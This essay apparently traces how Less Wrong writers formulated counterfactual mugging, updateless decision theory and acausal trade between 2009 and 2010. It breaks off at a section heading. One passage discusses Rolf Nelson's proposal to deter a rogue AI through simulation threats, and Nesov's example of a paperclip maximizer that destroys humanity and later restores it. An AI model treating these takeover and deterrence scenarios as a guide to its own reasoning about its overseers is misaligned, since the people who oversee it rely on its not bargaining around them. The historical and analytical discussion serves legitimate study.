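# How Less Wrong writers formulated acausal trade, 2009 to 2012

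## Background: predictors, policies and counterfactual mugging

Acausal trade is a proposed kind of exchange between agents who cannot affect or contact each other. Each agent gives the other something it wants, because each can work out that the other would do the same. Without communication or enforcement, the trade depends on how well each agent can predict the other's reasoning. For example, two civilisations in galaxies too far apart for any signal to cross could trade this way if each could guess what the other values and how it decides.

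The standard definition of acausal trade comes from Less Wrong, an internet forum about reasoning, where a small group of writers worked towards the idea between 2009 and 2012. They originally wanted a decision theory that an artificial intelligence could safely run. A decision theory is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs and preferences and returns the act it should choose. Much of the work goes back to Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a thought experiment in which a predictor asks for $100 and will give nothing back. Nesov posted it on the forum on 19 March 2009. It draws on two older puzzles and on a worry about machines that edit themselves.

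### An AI that can rewrite its own code

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI and human reasoning, started Less Wrong in February 2009 and seeded it with his essays from an older blog, Overcoming Bias, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Many readers came for practical advice on thinking better. Yudkowsky also had a larger project, Friendly AI, the forum's name for a powerful AI that shares human values. An Unfriendly AI is one that does not share them. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, which values only the number of paperclips.

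An AI of this kind could presumably read and change its own program. That makes a flaw in its decision theory more serious than the same flaw in a person. A person who reasons badly about some unusual class of problems mostly keeps doing so, but the AI may switch to a different rule that gives it better results, and the rule its builders checked would then no longer be in use.

In July 2009, a commenter on MBlume's *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) wrote that builders of a Friendly AI have to prove that certain properties of the program survive self-modification. Such proofs are harder if nobody can say how the AI will revise its own way of deciding. The commenter added that a rival AI might set up a strange situation in which the Friendly AI decides to destroy itself. Somebody asked why the builders wouldn't just write the modified AI to begin with if they could predict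 it. The answer was that self-modification is there for situations the builders did not foresee. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, Yudkowsky said that he worked on "decision systems stable under self-modification" and spent little time on theories without that stability.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are in points, with yours first. Other numbers with the same ranking would work too.

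| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best. In the prisoner's dilemma, your move has no effect on the other player's, so you compare your options with their move held fixed. Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if they cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect, so you defect. The other player reasons the same way, and you each get 1 when you could each have had 3.

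Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should choose the act it would most like to learn it had chosen. Formally, the agent calculates each act's expected value conditional on performing that act. This again leads to defection against a stranger whose choice is unrelated to yours, but it may lead to cooperation with someone who thinks much as you do. Let *p* be the chance that the other player's move matches yours, whichever move you make. Then cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*, so cooperating is better when *p* exceeds 5/7, about 71%.

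Well before 2009, philosophers had noticed that a choice can bear on distant events it does not cause. Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality, from 1985, is one version of this idea. Leslie (1991) imagined a perfect double in another half of the universe who must do whatever he does, so that he could have a bird killed there by throwing a stone in the right way here. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as real causation for getting things done. He found hints of the same conclusion in David Lewis's 1979 paper "Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem".

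Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, involves a very reliable predictor that Less Wrong writers call Omega. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Omega has already predicted your choice, and has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

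A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because nothing you do now can change whether the million is there, and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone. An evidential decision theorist takes one box, because choosing one is excellent evidence that the million is there. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *p*, the expected value of taking one box is $1,000,000*p* and that of taking both is $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − *p*), so one box is better for any *p* above 50.05%. The problem closely resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other player's cooperation corresponds to the million, and defecting, like taking the second box, gains you a little more whatever the other player does.

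People who take both boxes leave with $1,000, while people who take one leave with a million. Philosophers call this objection to taking both boxes "Why ain'cha rich?" Elga's *Newcomb University* (2020) presents it as comedy, with a campus tour where children, animals and freshmen are safe around the electrical outlets and only the shock-avoidance experts stick their fingers in. The traditional answer is that Omega happens to pay people for choosing badly. Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that, according to standard lore among decision theorists, being irrational would be better in some situations.

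That answer is harder to accept if the agent can change what sort of agent it is. Yudkowsky gave an example in August 2009, in the comments on Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An AI that follows causal decision theory can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and expects to meet Omega later that day. If Omega is going to inspect its code after 7, becoming a one-boxer will cause the million to be there, so the AI makes itself one-box in such cases. If Omega inspected the code a few seconds before 7, the change can't affect whether the million is there, so the AI remains a two-boxer for those cases. Yudkowsky thought the common-sense choice was to one-box regardless of when Omega inspected the code, but nothing in causal decision theory gives the AI a reason to do so.

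The usual objection to building in evidential decision theory rests on cases like one that Brian Skyrms published in 1980 and that Timelines Wiki quotes. In this case, a lesion causes hardening of the arteries, people with the lesion tend to eat more cholesterol, and the cholesterol slows the lesion down. Skyrms says that a rational man who believed all this would accept the Eggs Benedict. But eating it is evidence of having the lesion, so an agent who considers only what its choice is evidence of may refuse a breakfast that could only help. Yudkowsky and others on the forum were looking for a rule that would have an agent give up the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and still eat the eggs.

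### Nesov's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer gets rich. Nesov, a regular contributor to Less Wrong, said in the comments that he wanted a case where the choice he considered correct instead looks like losing.

Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and so it is asking you for $100. Your decision will change nothing else in reality. Omega then says that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you would hand over the $100 after tails. Omega can predict what you would do in a situation that never arises, it is always honest, and you know both of these things. Do you pay the $100?

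| What you do when Omega asks | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being a payer is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Being a refuser is worth nothing, because no money changes hands whichever way the coin lands. But you face the choice only after the coin has landed tails, when a payer loses $100, a refuser loses nothing, and neither can win the $10,000.

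Nesov ruled out several other reasons to pay. You hear of the game only after the coin has landed, because with advance warning you could sign a contract with a third party, agreeing to lose $1,000 if you ever refuse Omega, and after tails you would pay simply to avoid the larger loss. In a postscript, he added that you will never meet Omega again, so you have no reason to pay for the sake of later rounds. He also specified that the coin lands tails in practically all branches of the universe under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. A truly quantum coin would land both ways in different branches, and another you really would collect the money. A commenter suggested using a distant digit of pi as the coin. You don't know whether the digit is odd or even, so you give each a probability of one half, but the digit is the same in every branch.

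*Counterfactual Mugging*, LessWrong's later reference article on the problem, says that followers of both older theories, causal and evidential decision theory, refuse to pay. For the causal decision theorist, paying causes only a loss. The evidential decision theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the contents of the box are still unknown and the choice is news about them. In counterfactual mugging, the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so nothing it does can be good news about heads.

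One reader said the puzzle bothered him because he had come to the two blogs to learn how to win more often, and now following their advice seemed to mean doing something really stupid. He could not tell whether the stupid thing was wasting $100 or $4,950. In July, MBlume called the argument that followed the biggest hornet's nest he had ever seen on the site.

### Choosing a policy without updating

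Both sums are correct, but they use different probabilities. The first gives heads a probability of one half, which was correct before the toss, and the second gives it zero, which is correct now. Moving from the first to the second is called updating, and in ordinary life it is harmless. If you plan your day around a coin toss, for example, what you get after each outcome depends only on what you do after that outcome. You can therefore choose the best act for each outcome separately, and it makes no difference whether you choose before or after the toss.

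Omega breaks that separation. Write *a* for what you do when it asks for the money. Then

value of *a* = 0.5 × H(*a*) + 0.5 × T(*a*),

where H is what you get on heads and T what you get on tails. H(pay) is $10,000 and T(pay) is −$100, and both are zero for refusing. The act belongs to the tails branch, yet it appears in the heads term as well, because Omega's payment on heads depends on what you would have done on tails. An agent that updates on seeing tails deletes the heads term, and whatever is left tells it to refuse. If it keeps both terms, it pays.

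Keeping both terms amounts to choosing a policy, a complete rule for what an agent does after every observation it might make. An updateless agent compares whole policies using the probabilities it held before the observation, picks the best one, and takes the action that policy lists for what it actually observed. It uses the fact that the coin fell tails to look up its action, but still counts the heads outcome when comparing policies. In August 2009, in the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Nesov said there was little new in this, since it was ordinary expected value maximization applied "to a choice of strategy as a whole, or agent's source code".

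In the March thread, MBlume had tried to turn the idea into a rule that you should take whatever action your past self would have committed to, given perfect knowledge and your present preferences. He noticed that a past self with perfect knowledge would have known the coin was going to land tails, and would have committed to nothing. He then proposed that "What would you do in situation X?" and "What would you like to commit to doing in X?" should be the same question for a rational agent. Yudkowsky took up this version and argued that any agent that does not pay in such situations will rewrite itself into one that does, so a theory under which it refuses is unstable. This argument is persuasive for future muggings but weaker for the case Nesov described, where the coin has already landed. The agent then has no causal motive to rewrite itself, just as the AI at 7 a.m. had none to fix its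 behaviour towards an Omega who had looked a few seconds earlier.

One objector asked which state of information he should use to judge the bet. Before the toss he would want to have committed to paying, but after it he would want not to have. Using the information he actually has seemed to him the natural choice, and also the one that wins, at least in this world. MBlume's July post develops the problem by replacing the coin with a marble in an urn, which is either red or blue. Omega gives or takes 1,000 units of value depending on the colour, so at even odds the bet is worth exactly nothing. The person facing the bet has spent years estimating the colour, and the estimate has moved up and down. Because the stakes are equal, whether the bet is worth taking depends on which estimate is used, and "the probability before the observation" is ambiguous because there have been many observations.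 In August a commenter pointed out that an AI could at least use the beliefs its creator held when the AI was made.

Academic philosophers were debating a similar problem that spring. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had described agents who cannot bind themselves in advance and who reach disaster through a series of reasonable choices by following standard decision theory. They held that this does not count against the theory, because the disaster results from the agents' inability to bind themselves. Two months after Nesov's post, Meacham (2009) argued in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and that philosophers should reject it.

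### Who thought of it first

Yudkowsky had no solution to the mugging. In August 2009 he wrote that it fell outside the class of problems his theory dealt with, and he attributed it, with a question mark, to Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* came out in 2006. Dai, a programmer with a background in cryptography, corrected him. Dai wrote that credit for the no-update solution "really belongs to Nesov", as did credit for the problem. He claimed only to have understood Nesov's idea and restated it more clearly. He also advised Nesov to write longer posts, because readers almost had to have the same idea already to understand his comments.

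Drescher then joined the discussion and said that his book did contain a similar scenario, which he called the dual-simulation version of Newcomb's problem. In the relevant case, the agent finds the large box empty, and Drescher argues that it is still rational to give up the $1,000. He then listed what the two scenarios share. In both, the agent gives up a small sum for the sake of a larger reward that it would have received, because of that very sacrifice, if a random event had gone the other way. The agent knows that it did not. Both writers use the coin's original odds to evaluate the choice, and both think this is right in general, including in everyday situations. Both also note that the sacrifice is easier to justify with a quantum coin, whose original odds correspond to something physically real.

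The two versions differ in their mechanics. Drescher's predictor runs two simulations, while Nesov's needs only one. Drescher's agent has to deduce how the random event turned out, whereas Omega tells Nesov's agent the result. Drescher thought Nesov's version was clearer and more dramatic, and that the forum's analysis was more formal than his own.

Several people seem to have been close to the idea at about the same time, and Nesov contributed a version short enough to argue about. One of the August commenters said that he and a colleague had noticed the same decision rule about four months before Nesov posted it, but had not written it up properly because it did not seem like the central insight. A much later comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* cites a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran that Joshua Von Korff had also come up with a problem of this form.

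### Objections in the comments

A commenter called Caspian introduced No-mega, who is as honest and as good at predicting as Omega, and who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Why should you prepare for one of these beings and not the other? Suppose that you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so paying is better as long as *p* is below 99/299, about 33%. (A commenter who did this sum got 9/29, having made the prize ten times the payment instead of a hundred times.)

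The reply in the thread was that the agent commits to paying $100 only in the situation described, which includes Omega, and not to everyone who asks. This works as a defence of the thought experiment. But an updateless agent still depends on its starting beliefs about which predictors exist, and outside a thought experiment nobody can simply stipulate those beliefs.

Several readers argued for paying without relying on a new decision theory. They reasoned that Omega must simulate you to predict you, and that you cannot tell whether you are the simulation. If you are, paying the $100 causes the real you to receive $10,000, so even a causal decision theorist should pay. This argument assumes that Omega runs a simulation, which is not part of the problem. Omega might have a quicker method, and one reader suggested that it might only need to check which decision theory you follow.

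The most common objection was simply that the heads branch is not real. The coin landed tails, there will be no second round, and no other version of you exists anywhere to collect the money, so paying just makes you $100 poorer. One reader said he would gladly have taken the bet in advance and honored it after losing, but he saw no incentive to pay now, since zero is better than a negative number. Another regarded his alternate selves as other people. He would not hurt one of them badly to save himself $100, but he saw little reason to spend $100 on someone forever cut off from him.

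Chris Leong and a forum member called Cousin_it later independently devised a variant, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, that partly challenges this position. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 on either result, while someone who disregards the branch that did not happen gets nothing. So refusing ever to consider unreal branches can lose you money in the real one. It does not follow that you should pay in Nesov's original, where the person who pays after tails is simply worse off. LessWrong calls the original a "mixed-upside" case, meaning that the benefit goes to a possible self other than the one who pays.

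Nesov answered the objection in 2009 by accepting its premise. "There is no alternative self. None at all," he told the reader who thought of his other selves as different people. Nesov argued that the heads branch may be impossible under the laws of physics and exists only in your imperfect model of the world, and "You can't trade with a fiction". On his view, you decide in the real world, by preferences you already had about how things should go on both heads and tails, and the payment is not a gift to anybody. Learning that the coin fell tails tells you where you are, but Nesov saw no reason why it should change what you prefer. According to another comment in the thread, this argument does not extend to an agent built after the toss with preferences that cover only worlds where the coin fell tails. Such an agent has no reason to give Omega anything.

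## 2009: Dai and Nesov describe trade between possible worlds

In counterfactual mugging, one possible self makes a sacrifice for another, and both want the same thing. In the summer of 2009, Dai and Nesov discussed whether agents with quite different aims could make this kind of sacrifice for each other. They were commenting on Dai's *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), a post about probability that did not mention trade. Dai published it on 7 June, about two months before he set out his own decision theory.

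### An axiom that fails for copies

The Axiom of Independence is one of the assumptions behind expected utility theory, in which an agent scores each possible outcome, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. According to the axiom, if you prefer outcome A to outcome B, you should also prefer a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and otherwise a third outcome, C, over a gamble that gives B with probability *p* and otherwise C. Likewise, if you prefer the first gamble to the second, you should prefer A to B.

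If you prefer tea to coffee, for example, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives you tea on heads and a biscuit on tails to one that gives you coffee on heads and a biscuit on tails. The biscuit should make no difference, because you only get it when you get no drink.

Dai noticed that this reasoning fails when *p* stands for uncertainty about where or when you are, which philosophers call indexical uncertainty. In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons each. The first button gives you vaccine A and the second gives you vaccine B. The third gives A to the original and B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works, so you press the third button. But your preference between A and B then depends on which one your copy gets. If your copy gets A, you would rather have B, and vice versa.

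Separate scores for the two rooms can't capture this. Suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works and that it is equally likely to be either. Giving the two people different vaccines then always succeeds, while giving both the same one succeeds half the time. If you could score each room separately and add the scores, the two "same" outcomes (A and A, B and B) would have the same combined total as the two "split" outcomes (A and B, B and A), because each pair includes every score once. But the chances of success add up to 1 for the "same" outcomes and 2 for the "split" outcomes.

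A reply in the thread made the general point by counting. Two people who each press one of three buttons can produce nine combinations. Scoring each person's options separately gives only six numbers, which is not enough when the value of one person's choice depends on the other's.

Cousin_it restated the example as a game in which two people in numbered rooms each win $100 if they press different numbers, and asked what was supposed to be interesting about it. Dai answered that the solution never uses the probability of being in either room, and he wondered whether such probabilities mean anything.

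### From copies to possible worlds

Nesov replied that the problem was much wider. He wrote that independence fails for every kind of uncertainty because "possible worlds can trade with each other". He regarded the axiom as an approximation that works well enough until agents can study counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened had things gone differently. Two copies in one world can influence each other through ordinary physics, but two possible worlds are connected only if a mind in one can work out what a mind in the other would do. Omega provides that connection in counterfactual mugging.

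Dai asked what sort of decision theory could cope with this. Nesov proposed that an agent choose a whole strategy. You can think of one agent's actions at different times, or after different observations, as those of several cooperating agents with the same preferences. Nesov went further than he had in the mugging discussion by suggesting that the same process should cover agents with different preferences, including those that exist only in other possible worlds. They would all look for the strategy that is best for the whole group, and each would carry out its own part. He called this "one global decision".

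Dai thought that the implications were "fairly radical" and set out his reasoning in three steps.

Dai began with two agents in the same world who know each other's source code, the program that determines how each one decides. Yudkowsky had argued that such agents should cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Dai pointed out that adopting a common set of preferences can be a way of cooperating. If both agents work for a compromise between their preferences, both can end up better off than if each had worked only for itself.

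Next, Dai replaced one of the two agents with a counterfactual one. In this version, an agent in this world and an agent in another possible world have identified each other. Each should again adopt the common preferences, expecting the other to do the same.

Finally, Dai extended the arrangement to all agents in all possible worlds, who could either repeat the second step pair by pair or make a single "global trade." Either way, he concluded, all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents should end up with one set of preferences, a compromise among what all of them want. He added that these preferences might not take the form of maximizing expected utility.

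The argument depends mostly on the second step. In the first, each agent can read the other's program. Nobody can read the program of an agent that does not exist, so in the second step "identified" has to mean that each agent has worked out from general knowledge that the other could have existed, what it would want and how it would decide. The third step has a smaller gap. Two agents may agree on terms that no longer suit either of them once a third joins, so a series of pairwise deals may not produce the same compromise as a single deal among everyone.

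Nesov agreed with the conclusion and said he had already discussed it elsewhere, but he did not think the agents had to change what they individually wanted. He saw merging as a way of describing a system. You can describe three cooperating agents as three agents, as two agents (one of them a merger), or as one merged agent, and they behave the same under each description.

### A trade across a fork

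Another reader did not believe that possible worlds could trade. He argued that in the standard model, you are in one state of the world and have a set of possible future states, each with a probability. If those future states seem to interact, he said, you have represented them incorrectly.

Nesov answered with an example. History forks into two equally probable worlds, and agent A comes into existence in one and agent B in the other. Each can produce either U₁ units of what it values or U₂ units of what the other values, where U₂ is larger than U₁. Before the fork, the expected value for each agent is U₁/2 if each produces what it values, and U₂/2 if each produces what the other values.

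Nesov compared only these two cases. The table adds the other two to show what kind of game this is. It gives expected values before the fork, with A's first, for U₁ = 10 and U₂ = 30.

| | B works for A | B works for itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A works for B** | 15, 15 | 0, 20 |
| **A works for itself** | 20, 0 | 5, 5 |

Each agent gains 5 by working for itself, whatever the other does. Yet each gets 15 if both cooperate and only 5 if neither does. The same ranking holds for any U₂ greater than U₁, so this is always a Prisoner's Dilemma. The sceptic noticed this and objected that Nesov had only spread the standard dilemma across possible worlds, much as one might put two prisoners in different cells. He wrote that everyone knows the players would do better by cooperating, "but that doesn't make it happen". Nesov still needed to provide a mechanism for cooperation that would also work in the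 ordinary dilemma.

This criticism is fair. The example shows that there is something to gain from trade between possible worlds, but not how two agents could bring the trade about. Nesov had stated the missing condition, which is that each agent must be able to tell whether the other will keep to the deal. Omega has this ability by stipulation, but nobody in the thread explained how an agent without Omega's powers would get it. When another reader asked for a precise mathematical problem to which the theory applied, Nesov said that it was work in progress and that he would have written it up if he could state everything clearly.

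A third reader accepted counterfactual mugging but rejected the fork. He thought that whatever A makes for B is useless, because it exists in a world where B does not. Nesov replied that utility measures how well things go by an agent's preferences, and a measure has no location. If B places no value on events in A's world, then A cannot produce anything B values there, and the example does not apply. But if A can, B's absence does not reduce that value. People care about worlds they are absent from, and would not, for example, accept a penny a day for life in exchange for everyone else being tortured forever after their death. The reader agreed that he had confused utility with the action that produces it, but he still suspected that Nesov was applying the premise where it did not hold.

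He had some reason to, because the world after your death is real, whereas A's world, from B's point of view, never happened. In the discussion of the mugging, Nesov himself had told a reader that you cannot trade with a fiction. The two statements are compatible if "trade" loosely describes agents who each follow the strategy they would have preferred before the fork. Each agent then needs preferences about what happens in both branches, including the one that turned out not to exist.

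### The paperclip maximizer that restores humanity

Nesov applied the idea to Friendly and Unfriendly AI, the case that mattered most on the forum. He told Dai he had noticed a few weeks earlier that an Unfriendly AI would want to cooperate with a counterfactual Friendly AI. Humanity would therefore get "a slice of the future" even if it failed to build a Friendly AI, and the size of the slice would depend on how likely it had been to succeed.

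Nesov's example was a paperclip maximizer that wipes out humanity before it thinks about decision theory. As it works on its reflective consistency (roughly, making its present choices agree with the strategy it would endorse on reflection), it notices that events could have led to a Friendly AI instead. That AI would have set aside some of its resources for paperclips if it expected the same in return. So the paperclip maximizer gives human preferences some weight in its plans. It uses the information left over from the destruction to restore humanity, effectively building a Friendly AI. Nesov remarked that he ought to write a post about this, and gave part of the credit to Rolf Nelson's idea for deterring an Unfriendly AI.

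Nelson had made his proposal on the SL4 mailing list in August 2007. Suppose that a rogue AI may appear in 2040, and that it would convert the whole Earth into computing hardware to finish a certain long calculation, which is all it wants. In 2007 you publicly promise that if a Friendly AI appears instead, you will ask it to run a copy of the rogue AI, with the same goals and observations the original would have had. If the copy tries to destroy humanity, you will switch it off before it completes its calculation. If it spares humanity, you will let it finish. A real rogue AI that has read your promise cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy, so it may decide to spare humanity. It could give up little by doing so. In a draft that appears on the same blog as Nelson's *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), the rogue AI values taking over completely at 1 and taking over while leaving people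 reasonable freedom at 0.999. It should then leave people that freedom if it thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that it is the copy.

The draft also describes a coin toss between Alice, who can build a Friendly AI, and Bob, who would build a rogue one by mistake. Nobody else knows which of them is which. The toss decides who builds, and Alice announces beforehand that her AI will simulate Bob's. This closely resembles Nesov's fork, but the rogue AI has a different motive. Nelson's AI behaves because it might be inside a simulation that someone can switch off, which is a causal reason. Nesov's paperclip maximizer gives humanity a share even if it is certain that it is in the real world and that no Friendly AI exists.

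That difference removes one weakness of the earlier proposal. A later commenter on Less Wrong pointed out that a paperclip maximizer may not count simulated paperclips as paperclips, in which case it would have nothing to gain inside a simulation. Nelson's threat works better on an AI whose goal is to find the answer to a calculation, since an answer computed in a simulation is as good as any other. In Nesov's version, the counterfactual Friendly AI makes ordinary paperclips, though in a world that never came about.

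Nelson thought his plan had a small chance of working, but one large enough to be worth taking. One possible failure he listed was an AI that destroys the world before considering that it might be in a simulation. In an undated edit, he added that this could still be a partial win if the AI later changed its mind and recreated a world for people to live in. This is very close to Nesov's example, but without a date it is impossible to tell which of them thought of it first. The step from threat to cooperation may also have come early. Another later commenter recalled that a list member called Norman Noman and others had reworked Nelson's proposal in the original SL4 thread, so that rogue and friendly AIs all simulate one another and cooperate.

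### Probability as bargaining weight

A forum member called Orthonormal found the paperclip story fishy and was the first to object to it. Human values are a tiny fraction of the enormous number of possible sets of preferences, and many of the others conflict with each other. If the paperclip maximizer gives more weight to simpler preferences, as an agent that follows Occam's razor might, it would give almost no weight to something as complicated as human morality.

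Nesov replied that preferences count roughly in proportion to the probability that someone could have launched an AI that has them, not according to their simplicity. People were trying to build a Friendly AI and had a nontrivial chance of success, so human values get a nontrivial share. On this view, the share comes from those efforts, to the extent that they could have worked. Human values have no special standing, and being there first does not increase their share, because humans "in themselves claim no power".

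An AI's bargaining power would depend on how likely it was to exist. Suppose, using numbers that are not Nesov's, that there was a 10% chance of a Friendly AI and a 90% chance of a paperclip maximizer, that each would control the same resources, and that the number of paperclips is proportional to the resources spent on them. If the Friendly AI offered to spend 9% of its world's resources on paperclips, the offer would be worth 0.1 × 9% = 0.9% of a world's paperclips, judged before anyone knew which AI would exist. By the same measure, the paperclip maximizer would lose 0.9*x* by giving up a share *x* of its own resources, so it should agree to give up anything less than 1% in return. If the chance of a Friendly AI had been only 1%, the paperclip maximizer should give up at most about 0.09% for the same offer.

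At the limit of 1%, humans gain nothing from the deal if they too value resources in proportion to the amount, because a 90% chance of gaining 1% is worth exactly as much as a 10% chance of losing 9%. They gain if the first small share matters more to them than the last. This seems likely, since the first 1% would be the difference between extinction and survival, while losing 9% might matter little to a Friendly AI that already had a whole world.

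Another reader asked where these probabilities came from. He suspected Nesov of the mind projection fallacy, mistaking a feature of your own knowledge for a feature of the world. He argued that even if an AI can look back and assign some Friendly AI project a chance of success, it can also look further back, to a time when humanity might never have evolved. From there, countless other species could have built countless other AIs, and human preferences become negligible among all the possibilities, as Orthonormal had said.

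Nesov answered that an agent cares about counterfactual preferences only if whoever has them would help it in return. He suggested that most distant possibilities may "remain averaged out to nothing specific", because the information about them is too sparse or scrambled for an AI to work out what the other side would want done. An AI can trade only with a possible partner it understands well enough. A Friendly AI that people nearly built would share almost all its history with the paperclip maximizer, so the maximizer could work out its preferences much more easily.

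This gives a reason to ignore most of the crowd, but it leaves open the reader's question about probability. Someone might have put the chance of a Friendly AI at 10% in one year and 2% in another, and it is unclear from the answer which figure determines the share. MBlume raised the same difficulty for counterfactual mugging, using the example of a marble whose colour someone has spent years estimating. The answer also depends on how much an AI can find out. A more capable AI could presumably understand more remote partners, and each would reduce the share left for humans.

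### Dividing the gains

Dai accepted that probability would affect bargaining power, and asked what compromise should result from a given list of agents with their probabilities, preferences and resources. He also asked whether the rule for choosing it had to be uniquely fair or obvious, so that everyone could agree to it without discussion. Agents in different possible worlds cannot negotiate, and if each picks a different reasonable rule, they may all make concessions that do not match.

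Nesov's partial answer was that the cooperation of the whole group has to be a Pareto improvement over any cooperation among a part of it, making nobody worse off and at least somebody better off. He also suggested treating each agent as a bundle of elementary preferences, each weighted by how much control it has over the world. He thought that including all these preferences in the global cooperation and applying the Pareto condition to every possible subset might give enough constraints to determine the fair strategy.

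Dai recognised something similar in cooperative game theory, which studies the agreements that groups of players can reach when agreements are binding. He had in mind the core, the set of feasible outcomes that no player or group of players can improve on by acting on their own. He was only just learning cooperative game theory and posted an introduction to it on Less Wrong on 16 July, so this part of the discussion probably dates from the five or so weeks before that.

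Nesov did not see the connection at first, because the joint strategy he had in mind did not have to be stable. A player might well do better by departing from it. Dai used a Prisoner's Dilemma to show that an outcome in the core need not be stable in that sense either.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

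A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. The outcome (2, 2) is not an equilibrium, because either player can defect and get 3. The only equilibrium in this game is (0, 0), where a player who switches to cooperating gets −1.

To find the core, you ask what players can guarantee themselves if they leave the agreement. A player who leaves can defect and be sure of at least 0, so Player 1 would reject (−1, 3) and Player 2 would reject (3, −1). The two together would reject (0, 0), because they could both have 2, so only (2, 2) remains. Player 1 might prefer 3, but can't get it by leaving, because Player 2 would then have no reason to cooperate. Dai suggested thinking of two phases. In the first, anybody may publicly leave the agreement and form a different one. In the second, the players act, and nobody may deviate from what they agreed.

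The comparison with Nesov's idea is apt and makes two of the difficulties easier to see. The theory assumes binding agreements, but agents in separate possible worlds have no court to hold them to the second phase. They would have to rely on their ability to predict each other instead. The core can also contain more than one outcome. If the players in Dai's game may agree on a lottery between the four results, the core includes (2, 2) but stretches from (2⅔, 0) to (0, 2⅔), measured in average payoffs. At either end, one player takes all the gains from cooperating. The definition of the core does not favour the even split, so the core could not by itself be the rule that Dai had asked for.

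In a later year, someone returned to the thread to ask whether "cooperation" was a misleading word. Agents that never interact could apparently produce a Pareto improvement by accident, by changing how they make decisions, which is not much like a trade. Nesov agreed that it was better to speak only of an "acausal morally relevant interaction" in which the agents pursue their own goals. He also said he disagreed with how his earlier self, "Nesov_2009", had treated preference as a magical substance inherent in parts of things. His later view seems to rule out the elementary preferences from which he had once hoped to derive a fair division.

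## August 2009 to February 2010: updateless decision theory is written down

In June 2009 Dai asked what sort of decision theory could handle trade between possible worlds. On 13 August he posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which outlines a decision theory but does not discuss trade. He said he wrote it because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own theory soon. The post combined ideas from the forum with some of Dai's own. The theory had no name at first, but the forum came to call it updateless decision theory (UDT).

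### The agent as a program

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, which holds all its memories and sensory data. It must return another string, Y, as its decision. "Run S" doesn't explain how to choose Y, because the question is what S should be.

To compare Y with an alternative Z, the agent works out what would follow if S, given input X, returned Y instead of Z. Suppose a program P calls S as a subroutine with input X. If S returns Y, P continues with Y, and anyone who knows P's code can trace how this affects what P does. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y.

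Logical consequences are broader. A program P′ might never call S and instead call S′, different code that always returns the same output as S. Choosing the output of S then also settles what S′ returns, and so affects how P′ runs. The link can also be partial, as when S′ returns only the first bit of what S returns, or agrees with S on only some inputs.

This lets the theory handle predictors that work in different ways. An Omega that runs a copy of the agent's code is a case of computational consequences. The theory also covers an Omega that reaches the same answer by a shortcut, as long as its answer depends logically on the agent's. The argument that you might be the simulation, by contrast, works only if Omega runs one.

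Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that contains S. The agent may not know which program that is, so its designer gives it a list of world programs, P₁, P₂ and so on, together with a utility function. The utility function scores whole combinations of execution histories E₁, E₂ and so on, where each history is a complete record of how the corresponding program runs. If the agent's preferences about each world don't depend on what happens in the others, this reduces to the familiar form of a probability for each program and a separate utility for each history. The general form also covers an agent that wants at least one world to preserve a certain species and cares much less whether a second does too. Separate scores for each world could not express that preference, just as separate scores for each room failed in the vaccine example.

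The last component is a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how the histories would go if S returned a given output. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), wrote the whole rule compactly. Let *E* stand for one combination of histories, *U*(*E*) for its utility, and *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) for the probability the mathematical intuition gives to *E* if the algorithm returns *Y* on input *X*. Then

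EU_X(*Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

summed over every *E*, and the agent returns the *Y* for which this total is highest. Dai described a brute-force search through the outputs only to keep the explanation simple. He also called the use of expected utility here a temporary placeholder, since nobody had shown that it was the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

### Counterfactual mugging in a few lines of code

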